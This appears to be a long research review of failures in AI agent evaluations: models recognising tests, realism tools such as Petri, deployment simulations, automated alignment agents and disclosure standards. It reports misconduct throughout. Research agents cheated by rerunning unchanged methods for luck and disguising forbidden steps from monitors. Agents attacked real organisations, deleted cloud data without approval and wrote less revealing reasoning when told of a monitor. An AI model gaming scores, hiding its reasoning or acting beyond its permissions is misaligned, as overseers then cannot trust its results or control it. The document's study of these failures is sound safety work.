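| Unintended harm in office software, Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Falsified research data, Astra | 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) | 0 of 20,000 |

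AISI ran the cyber tests in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Attacks were about 30 times rarer when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In the office tests, OpenAI added a policy on when to ask the user for approval. In the data test, Apollo Research explained in the prompt what harm inaccurate data would cause.

The approval policy more than halved Sol's rate but barely changed Astra's, so a prompt's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) similarly warn in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that the hundredfold result applies to one evaluation and "does not establish a general safety multiplier".

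### How often models say they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting statements such as "this looks like a test of alignment" in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting.

In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that such statements rose sharply during part of o3's training. OpenAI later described this training in more detail in a post on "metagaming", its term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. The training was meant to improve capabilities, included no alignment tests and came before any safety training. Yet the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, although metagaming more broadly increased on both kinds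 of test.

Training for better behaviour can also make a model more aware that it is being tested. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), says that some of the alignment training in the same study at least doubled this awareness.

Apollo tested Astra in six environments before its release. OpenAI reports that at the second-highest reasoning effort, 41.1% of Astra's samples contained a statement that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the chain of thought of Sol, the more recent predecessor. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo had earlier found a rate of 16% for Sol and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The Sol figure seems inconsistent with the lack of access. If both GPT-5.5 figures are right, they differ by 15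 points, so such percentages mean little unless the environments, reasoning effort and exact model version are also reported.

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because of this awareness and the short testing period. A simple formula shows how much awareness could hide:

measured rate = a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₂

Here a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, p₁ is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and p₂ is how often it misbehaves in the others. In the data test, Astra's measured rate was 0.17% and Sol's was 36% (36 of 100 runs). If Astra recognised 41.1% of its runs as tests and never misbehaved in them (a = 0.411, p₁ = 0), its rate in the remaining runs, p₂, would be 0.29%, still far below Sol's measured rate.

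Astra would have to recognise about 99.5% of the runs as tests to hide a rate as high as Sol's. Stated awareness was therefore too infrequent to explain the gap between the models, and unstated awareness could explain it only if it occurred in nearly every run.

### Why statements are a poor count

A model can recognise a test without writing that it has. In one test OpenAI studied, the agent records values above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of o3's capability training and its release, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about oversight. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell these explanations apart.

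Searching for obvious words such as "test" also misses cases. As training went on, the model increasingly referred to oversight with terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". OpenAI found these terms only through extensive manual review. Astra poses a further problem because it has more control over its chain of thought than Sol does. In one evaluation, OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it write much shorter reasoning.

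A model's statements can also exaggerate its awareness of being tested. OpenAI found signs of such awareness in 0.76% of its staff's real coding sessions, where the model was presumably wrong to suspect a test. In the incidents at Anthropic, models described real systems as simulated and attacked them. A model that writes about being tested also may not change its behaviour as a result. In another of OpenAI's tests, o3 reasoned about oversight more and more during training, but its rate of misbehaviour was about the same at the end as at the start.

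Recognising an alignment test can make a model behave worse. The model may wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obedience to dangerous instructions, or it may act carelessly because it believes that nothing in a toy environment matters. The percentage of statements in which a model suspects a test therefore doesn't show whether the result makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

OpenAI tries to narrow the count to cases of "oversight gaming", where the model acts on its reasoning about oversight in a way that undermines the result. A second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether the behaviour followed from that reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement does not establish causation, since it relies on interpreting the chain of thought.

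### Changing what the model believes

Researchers can test whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour by adding or removing it. Hobbhahn reports that removing it made covert misbehaviour more common and adding it made covert misbehaviour less common. This is direct evidence that awareness can make a model look safer than it is. But the experiments changed only the awareness that researchers could find, so they don't estimate the effect of awareness that a model never expresses.

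OpenAI varied the incentive in a test of o3. In the first version, it told the model that it was taking a test and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave the model a reason to underperform. In the second, a score below the threshold would block deployment. During training, the model's awareness of being evaluated rose significantly only in the first version. The incentive to misbehave seems to have contributed to this awareness. Tests of misbehaviour usually need such an incentive, so this clue is difficult to remove.

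Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, allows larger experiments on realism. A researcher writes a short seed instruction describing a scenario. An auditor model then converses with the target model, playing the user and inventing the results of any tool calls. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of cue that can make a model suspect it is being tested. Task-driven cues belong to the scenario, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information. Environment-driven cues are flaws in the simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly or tools that give inconsistent answers. Anthropic tried to remove environment-driven cues by rewriting the seed instructions with more concrete detail and adding a classifier that made the auditor redo any unrealistic message before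 the target saw it.

Anthropic then tested ten target models with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the new instructions reduced stated awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so if 40% of a model's transcripts had contained such statements, about 21% still would with both changes.

Misbehaviour stayed broadly the same for most models. If those models behaved perfectly whenever they voiced suspicion, a fall in awareness from 40% to 21% should have raised the measured rate of misbehaviour by about a third. The absence of a clear rise suggests that stated awareness had a smaller effect than this. However, Anthropic had made the opportunities for misbehaviour appear later and less conspicuously, and some models missed them, which is probably why several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative.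 These missed opportunities could have partly offset a rise in misbehaviour caused by lower awareness.

In related work from its fellowship programme, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from deployed agents. It measured how realistic the audits were with a "realism win rate", apparently the share of comparisons in which a judge takes the audit for real use. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking, but the amount of reward hacking did not change significantly.

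These results may be compatible with Hobbhahn's. A model has a reason to hide covert behaviour from an examiner. But if training has made cheating on tasks a habit, as METR suspects, the model may cheat whether or not it thinks the situation is real. Anthropic's later experiments on its own incidents fit this explanation, since Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking as the signs that its target was real became clearer. The effect of awareness probably depends on whether the model expects anyone to object to what it is doing, so researchers would have to measure that effect separately for each behaviour.

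### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make tests more like real use. Anthropic has released Dish, an add-on for Petri that can run tests with a model's real system prompt and scaffold. Dish addresses the scaffold problem as well as the realism problem, because it measures behaviour in the setup that customers get.

Even a perfect copy of the scaffold still leaves the cues that come from the task itself. A test of whether an agent will steal a password has to include a password it could steal. If the evaluator makes the opportunity less obvious to avoid suspicion, the agent may not notice it, and its score will improve only because it missed the opportunity.

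Realism also conflicts with containment. AISI gave its agents real internet access in July, and they reached real organisations. Its later test of Astra was safer because language models simulated every tool, but Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted inaccuracies. OpenAI says it is unclear how much these suspicions influenced Astra's attacks. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the 12% rate is much weaker evidence of danger. But other models have called real targets fake, so evaluators can't safely assume that this explains Astra's attacks.

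### Tasks drawn from real use

OpenAI's deployment simulation method tests models on tasks from real use instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's past use of Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the models Sol and Astra each write a new one. Another model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A monitor then rated the severity of any misbehaviour.

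Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, and Sol received 73. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced awareness of being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

The tasks came from real work, but the simulation did not fully hide that it was a test. Astra showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 9.6% of its trajectories and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI gives more weight to another measure, because several different models had produced the original sessions. It asked Sol to pick the real trajectory from a pair, and Sol chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect simulation. This is reassuring about the simulation's general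 quality, but Sol may not notice the same flaws as Astra.

A larger objection is that the monitor relied on the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. Checking only the agents' actions would help settle this, at least for conspicuous harm such as deleted files.

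Past tasks also limit what the method can find. OpenAI warns that use by its own staff differs from use by customers. Each model wrote only one new turn, so the simulation could not reproduce an attack that develops over days, as the one on Hugging Face did. A new model may also receive tasks that nobody gave earlier models.

### Reading the model's internal states

If models stop writing about tests, researchers could use probes to look for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognises one. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a particular piece of information in the numbers a network computes as it runs. In principle, a probe for evaluation awareness could detect that a model suspects it is being tested even when its chain of thought doesn't mention it.

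To build and check a probe that detects whether a model recognises a test, researchers need examples in which they know what the model believes. OpenAI is using current models' statements to check possible detectors while those statements are still readable. This is sensible, but the statements are the same unreliable evidence that the probe is meant to replace. A probe that agrees with them perfectly may have learned to detect talk about tests, and may fail when a model recognises a test without saying so.

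A second objection applies if developers use the probe in training. OpenAI warns that training against a probe or the chain of thought may teach the model to avoid detection. Developers can reduce this risk by using the probe only for measurement, but some risk remains if they repeatedly adjust their training until the probe gives a good result.

### Which faults infrastructure could repair

The easiest fault to deal with is that results depend on the scaffold and prompt. An evaluation harness could run every propensity test in at least two setups, the product's own and a bare research setup, and store both rates with the number of runs. In Inspect, this mostly means supplying a second solver. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record of the scaffold that includes its exact configuration at the start of each run and any important changes during the run. With such records, readers could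 see which setup a published rate describes. They would still need to know how often each setup occurs in use, which usually only the developer can estimate.

Better software can also remove many of the cues that come from the environment. Working tools in a real container return more consistent results than a language model improvising the tools' output, and with a shared library of realistic codebases and system prompts, each laboratory would not have to write its own. The increase from 4.6% to 32.8% in Anthropic's audits suggests that such materials help a great deal, though a judge could still usually tell the audit from real use.

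A model may also recognise a test by the temptation it contains, which researchers cannot remove because it is what they need to study. A harness cannot establish what a model believes if the model writes nothing about it, so finding out depends on progress in interpretability, the study of how neural networks represent information. Running Apollo's data test more times would not show whether Astra was honest or had recognised the test.

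## Automated alignment research that depends on a score

When an alignment failure has a usable test, AI agents can already do much of the work of fixing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned ten failures, one at a time, to research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents invented training methods, tried them on small open models and built on whatever raised the score, which improved on all ten failures.

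### Ten failures and one number

| Failure | What the tests penalise | Model to be fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer because the user believes otherwise | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
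| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
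| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

The agents try to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, disguise harmful requests with a string of adversarial text, a role-play persona or rewording. Some graders apply fixed rules, while others are language models that read an answer or a whole conversation.

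On each benchmark, a method's result is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

share closed = (trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that starts at 60% and reaches 84% has gained 24 of a possible 40 points, so it has closed 60% of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 60% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 60%, while one that closes 90%, 90% and 0% has the same arithmetic mean but scores zero. Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise. A one-point error in the raw score becomes 2.5 points for a model that starts at 60% and 10 points for one that starts at 90%.

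A model that refuses everything would resist jailbreaks perfectly, so the study also tests general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. It disqualifies a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient, because on a test of 500 questions where the original model scores 70%, the trained model could lose about eight points and still pass. So Chen and colleagues claim only that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

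### Propose, train, score, select

Before the loop starts, four agents survey the published research on the failure. Five research agents then work on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

To propose a method, an agent reads the survey and the shared leaderboard, searches the web and ranks a few ideas. It describes its choice in a short paper that covers the training objective and the data but contains no results. The system freezes this paper before training, so the agent can't change its explanation to fit the score. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects it if the training data come from a benchmark, the agent itself or any larger or more advanced model. Without this rule, an agent could write thousands of good answers and train the small model to imitate them. A second monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes.

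The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scores the trained model and returns the share closed on each benchmark. The agent knows the benchmarks' names and the original model's scores but never sees the test questions. It posts the result and the code to a forum where the other four agents can build on them, then starts a new session with a memory file of what it has tried.

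After roughly 150 methods, the researchers choose from the leaders on the leaderboard the one that scores highest on a held-out benchmark, which tests the same failure but which the agents are never told about. They then run this method on larger models and on Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool.

The agents mostly refined known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the target model generate its own non-sycophantic answers and then learn from them, an approach that builds on a technique published in 2023. Sharing results and reading the literature both seemed to help, but Chen and colleagues ran each version of the system only once. Removing the forum lowered the sycophancy score from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. The two starting figures differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

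### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

The leaderboard ranks methods by noisy scores, so the winner is probably both good and lucky. Suppose an agent team tries 150 methods that close 40% of the gap on average, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 150 random draws is on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean.

| | All methods equally good | Methods differ (standard deviation of 4 points) |
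|---|---|---|
| Best score on the leaderboard | 48% | 53% |
| True value of that method | 40% | 48.5% |
| Overstatement | 8 points | 5 points |

In the first case, the leaderboard shows a rise of 8 points even though every method is worth 40% and the search has found no improvement. In the second, the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, which combines real differences of 4 points with noise of 3 (√(4² + 3²) = 5). The winner is better than average, but only 16/25 of its lead is real. Trying more methods produces a better winner but also increases the amount by which its score overstates its quality.

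A new test removes this bias because the winner's luck on the old test does not carry over. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had done nothing, the chance of this happening all ten times would have been about one in a thousand.

The held-out test loses some of this protection once researchers use it to choose among methods. If five leading methods are equally good and the held-out score also has 3 points of noise, the highest-scoring one will look about 3.5 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore treat Petri as the final test, since they didn't use it to select anything in the main experiment. On Petri, models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every type of failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

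A held-out benchmark also guards against methods that can produce a real improvement in a model's answers on one test without changing its behaviour elsewhere. When the researchers gave the agents only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

Some agents tried to exploit the noise directly. The researchers' monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 trajectories (2.4%), and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the monitor. Only one cheat, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported method. Opus 4.8 made the final decision on whether Opus 4.8 agents had cheated, so the true number could be higher.

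In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It could create training data but not new training methods, and the score it had to improve came from Petri instead of the public benchmarks. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The best version used about 2,400 examples, compared with roughly 300,000 pairs of answers for Tülu 3, an open model with a published training recipe. Because Petri was both the target and the measure, 65% is probably too high for the reason the table shows, and the real gap may be wider than seven percentage points.

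### The agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The research team then implemented each idea, trained the target model with it three times and scored the results.

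The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, for two reasons. The agents saw a score after every attempt and could correct their mistakes, while the researchers submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. The lack of feedback is a particular disadvantage under the geometric mean, because an idea that works well on two benchmarks but not on a third scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

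The agents could have won just because they made more attempts. There were about four human ideas per failure. If the agents' methods and the human ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of the 154 attempts at a given failure would still come from the agents 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven failures about 83% of the time. So the result is weak evidence that an agent has better ideas than a researcher, though this doesn't count against the size of the agents' lead on deception.

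Making many attempts is an advantage for someone who needs a fix, because each attempt is cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the graphics processor, so running five agents for 48 hours costs at most $960. One human idea cost up to $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. The authors suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

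Starting from a researcher's idea also did not help the agents, which did about as well in 30 such runs as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Agents may still need human research, since both groups began by reading human-written literature.

### Research without an automatic score

The same model did much worse when success could not be reduced to a number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. They gave each question to an Opus 4.8 agent with six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and open internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work as they would grade a conference submission.

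The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They gave higher marks for originality, 3 and 2 out of 4, but found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had proposed directions close to the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards and spent less than half of their budgets for model use.

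The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The sample was also only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so it is less likely that a problem with one scaffold caused them.

Blind peer review would avoid the authors' bias, but its results are noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A laboratory can also generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and announce only the acceptances, which creates the same problem as best-of-150. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

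The lack of a score only partly explains the agents' failure. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents therefore had a fairly accurate warning that their work was poor, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings. A bad review shows that a study has failed, but not which of many possible changes would fix it. In the alignment experiments, by contrast, an agent could try a change and usually learn within a few hours whether it had helped.

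### Can models build the tests?

If agents make fast progress wherever a test exists, they could speed up alignment research much more by also designing the tests. METR tried having models design tests for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America.

This result is more discouraging if METR's staff scored many designs. If they scored ten and found none useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26%, but if they scored 100, it could hardly exceed 3%. The result also needs to be compared with how often the same staff would find a colleague's proposal useful, since most first ideas for an experiment are probably not worth running. "Useful" is the press report's wording, and a yes-or-no summary can leave out designs that were nearly useful.

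Models can already build parts of a test. Petri's auditor, for example, improvises a conversation from a researcher's short description. But the researcher still decides what to test, and someone has to check that the test measures it. Chen and colleagues included a benchmark in their study only after extensive validation. They propose a tool that would generate a realistic test for a newly discovered failure from a few examples. METR's result suggests that such a tool would need a lot of human supervision for now.

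A model that designs evaluations also has no obvious score to improve. Researchers could reward it for writing tests that models fail, but models fail broken tests too, as the coding benchmarks showed.

### Failures without a benchmark

The three studies suggest that agents make fast progress on alignment problems when a score soon shows whether an idea worked. There is little evidence yet that agents can do research whose quality people have to judge, but this conclusion rests on only two rejected papers and one exercise in designing tests. The studies also set different standards. To succeed in the alignment study, an agent had to improve a small model's behaviour, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper worthy of a leading conference. A minor variation on a known method could meet the first standard but fail the second.

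It is also unclear whether the ten failures represent the ones that matter most. Chen and colleagues chose them because researchers have studied them widely and a deployed model could plausibly show them. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. An agent has no score to improve for those failures, and a developer who sees the ten scores rise may become more confident in a model whose worst failure is not among the ten. The study also did not test whether the improvements last if a developer then trains the model heavily on other tasks.

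Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If each attempt took 48 hours to score, five agents could test only five methods in the time they now take to test about 150. Alignment research would still progress, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse outcome, in which automated research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developers then wrongly believe they have aligned the next model. This could happen even if no agent sabotages the work, because many tasks in alignment research have no clear criterion of success, and human judgement of them is also unreliable.

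Chen and colleagues consider their own experiments safer because benchmarks decide what works. In an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" makes the decision. The current version refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, and its title drops "reliably". The change is justified because fallible people choose the benchmarks and language models grade some of the answers. If the graders for an alignment failure share a blind spot, 150 attempts to raise the score are likely to find it, and a held-out benchmark with the same blind spot will also show the gain.

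## What the cases have in common and where they differ

An agent test can produce a wrong number in many ways, including when two graders share a blind spot. The table below compares the main faults in the eight cases. "Headroom" means a test still has tasks hard enough to show what a model can't do.

| Case | Property that failed | Size of the effect | How it came to light | What repair needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
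| Bugs in Inspect | Reproducibility across versions | Not estimated | AISI's list of fixes | Code fixes; the version stored with each result |
| METR's time horizon | Headroom | 11 hours to over 270 for one model | Wide intervals, few long tasks left | Longer tasks, human timings, human graders |
| One model in different setups | Reliability | 6 points from memory limits; 2 to 6 points across ten identical runs | A mismatch with the official leaderboard; repeated runs | Stated limits, more runs, paired comparisons |
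| HAL and τ²-bench | Validity; reproducibility after regrading | 13 points between scaffolds; up to 82 points after regrading | Replays of stored tool calls | A published graded fraction; separate records for agent and grader |
| Coding benchmarks | Validity | Faults in about 16% and 30% of tasks | Engineers' reviews of suspect tasks | Expert review, versioned repairs, new tasks |
| Cyber tests in 2026 | Isolation | Agents from three evaluators' tests acted against real organisations | Security alerts and stored trajectories | Layered network limits, live monitoring, solvable tasks |
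| Tests that models recognise | Validity of propensity tests | Over a hundredfold between setups; effect of recognition unknown | Reruns in the product's setup; models' written reasoning | Rates for both setups; no known repair for silent recognition |
| Automated alignment research | Validity where no automatic score exists | Gains on ten failures with a score; two open-ended papers rejected | Held-out tests; review by experts | Tests for unmeasured failures; expert judges |

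The effects are in different units, so the table can't rank the faults by importance. It also includes only published faults, so it is a poor guide to how common such faults are in unaudited benchmarks.

### Wrong numbers that look ordinary

Most of these faults produced numbers that a careful reader would have accepted. HAL's 13-point gap, for example, was no larger than gaps that scaffolds do cause. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. Such a comparison led Anthropic to its container problem, but this method can't catch a fault whose result looks normal.

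*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes such a fault in a local copy of a coding competition's scoring system. The agent software mislabeled tool output because of a word in the model's name, so the model read different text from what it would read in the competition. The local setup solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks, compared with 4 and 4 on the competition's platform. The error showed up only in the token counts. Prompts rebuilt with the wrong label matched the server's counts in 106 of 114 calls, and prompts rebuilt with the right label matched in none.

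The error may have been harmless. In a later experiment with 4,620 runs, Nguyen tested four differences of this kind and detected no change in the success rate, but could not rule out a fall of about five points. AI agents wrote the code and the analysis under one person's supervision, so the results need an independent check. But no one could have detected the error or its effect from the scores alone.

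In most of the cases, someone had to replay tool calls, read tasks or check network traffic to find the fault. METR's shortage of hard tasks is an exception, since it showed in the confidence intervals. An evaluator who keeps only the scores can't do these checks later.

A grading error can also distort other statistics more than it distorts the average score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. If an agent solves a τ-bench task and says it is confident, but is marked wrong because the answer key is wrong, it looks overconfident. When the Princeton researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors, nearly every agent's ability to predict its own failures appeared to improve.

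The instruments also change about as fast as the models, so an audit goes out of date quickly. AISI published eleven versions of Inspect in October 2026, Terminal-Bench had two major releases in two months, and METR replaced its task suite twice in a year.

### What each repair costs

Some repairs would take a competent programmer only days or weeks, such as raising a memory limit, pinning the version of a container image or publishing the fraction of runs that the grader scored. But someone with the time and authority has to make them, and HAL's published numbers were still wrong two months after Liu reported the errors.

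Correcting for lucky results also takes fairly little work, though the finding may disappear. Nguyen tried three changes to a coding agent that had each come out ahead in their first tests, by 1.0 to 6.2 points, and then tested each once on new tasks with a pass rule fixed in advance. Two slightly lowered the score. The third raised it by 4.1 points but missed the required level of significance. When Nguyen reran the unchanged agent on the same tasks, its score moved by 1.2 points.

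Other repairs need money and experts. METR, for example, needs to time humans on longer tasks. OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems took at least 828 reviews, since six or more engineers examined each problem. This work also has to continue as new models come out.

Nobody knows how to fix two of the faults just by spending more money. The International Network calls measuring awareness that a model doesn't express "an open line of research". The other fault is in judging open-ended work. Experts can do it, but they disagree, and a language model trained to imitate their judgements may copy their mistakes. The network also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score and away from what they wanted to measure.

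Faults within a single case can differ greatly in how hard they are to fix. Anthropic could have closed its unintended internet connection quickly, but building a simulated internet realistic enough for a skilled attacker is expensive. Neither measure changes a model's tendency to ignore boundaries.

### Most of the evidence concerns capability

The time horizons, coding scores, customer service results and most of the noise measurements come from tests of what agents can do. The cyber incidents also began as capability tests, but they gave some evidence of what agents tend to do. Direct evidence about alignment tests comes mainly from the last two cases, and much of it comes from developers testing their own models.

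Faults in containers, scaffolds and graders can affect both capability tests and tests that count harmful actions, but they may change the conclusion in opposite directions. If a harness stores a missing grade as 0, the agent looks weaker in a capability test but safer in a test that counts harmful actions. For example, if an agent does something harmful in 20% of runs and the grader skips half of all runs at random, the recorded rate is 10%. An alignment method that changed only how the agent ends a conversation could therefore appear to halve the harm if the new ending prevented the grader from running in half of the runs.

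Chen's tests with known answers would help here. The grader must flag a scripted agent that takes the harmful action and pass one that behaves well. But such scripts are easier to write for deleting a database than for sycophancy, where people may disagree about whether an answer is tactful or dishonest.

Official guidance is weakest on alignment tests. The International Network's guide excludes tests of propensities and safeguards, and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that the US draft covers capability, security and robustness but does not treat safe behaviour as a separate subject.

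### What evaluators would have to disclose

Gertler and colleagues call their proposed record of an agent's setup a portable specification. It covers eight parts:

- planning and stopping rules
- context and memory
- tools
- standing instructions
- the sandbox
- permissions
- checks and logs
- the runtime, including retries and time limits

The cases keep the sandbox and permissions separate because either can fail alone. An agent can delete valuable files inside a secure sandbox, and an approval rule can't stop a program that has escaped the sandbox.

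An evaluator would record the released version, the parts that may change, the configuration at the start of each run, any important changes to it, and the final configuration and outcome. For each change, the record would include the old and new values, who requested it and who authorised it. This matters because some agents now edit their own scaffolds. For example, an agent might change a test to accept incomplete work, give a new tool permission to write files, and then switch off the approval rule for that tool. Each change might look minor, but together they remove much of the operator's control.

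Claude Code, the example in the proposal, does not automatically produce the three records for individual runs, though its logs allow a partial reconstruction. Developers may also resist publishing details they consider trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues think leaderboards and large customers could require the record as a condition of listing or purchase.

The evidence cited to show that setups matter varies in strength. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 tasks on a mobile programming benchmark with one scaffold and 12% with another. This sixfold difference could be luck, since it is the difference between solving one task and solving six. A set of scaffold changes that raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 72 out of 169 is stronger evidence.

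The draft guideline AI 800-2 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that includes CAISI, covers more of the evaluation process. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 draft is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. According to the comments from Princeton and The Box Commons, the draft advises evaluators to document the scaffold, budgets and stopping conditions, consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages, and qualify their claims. It also lists releasing trajectories as an emerging practice.

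Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to make repeated runs and reworded instructions standard requirements. In their study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. They define reliability broadly, to include consistency and the ability to predict failure.

A companion document, AI 800-3, covers statistics. NIST's *New Report*, like Wang, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on similar questions, and NIST asks evaluators to state which one a score describes. Like Miller, NIST also distinguishes variation between questions from chance variation between attempts. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but they answered individual questions about tables much more consistently than those about logical fallacies.

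The International Network's guide has the most practical list of records to keep: the model version, provider, exact code version, prompts, settings and full logs, including those of any model used as a grader. Evaluators should also report uncertainty and any statements in which the model says it is being tested, document the settings they tried and rejected, and keep the final test questions separate from those used for tuning.

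However, following its advice on version numbers could hide important changes, because a bug fix would change only the last part of the number. The correction to τ²-bench's banking grader was release 1.0.1, yet it reversed four rankings. Terminal-Bench's scheme is more useful for a reader with old scores.

*What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, Canada's industry department, recommends that evaluators disclose any relationship with the developer, in addition to the purpose, method, system settings and limits of the test. It also recommends withholding dangerous material, methods for defeating safeguards and a large share of the test questions. Governments and other trusted evaluators could see more than the public.

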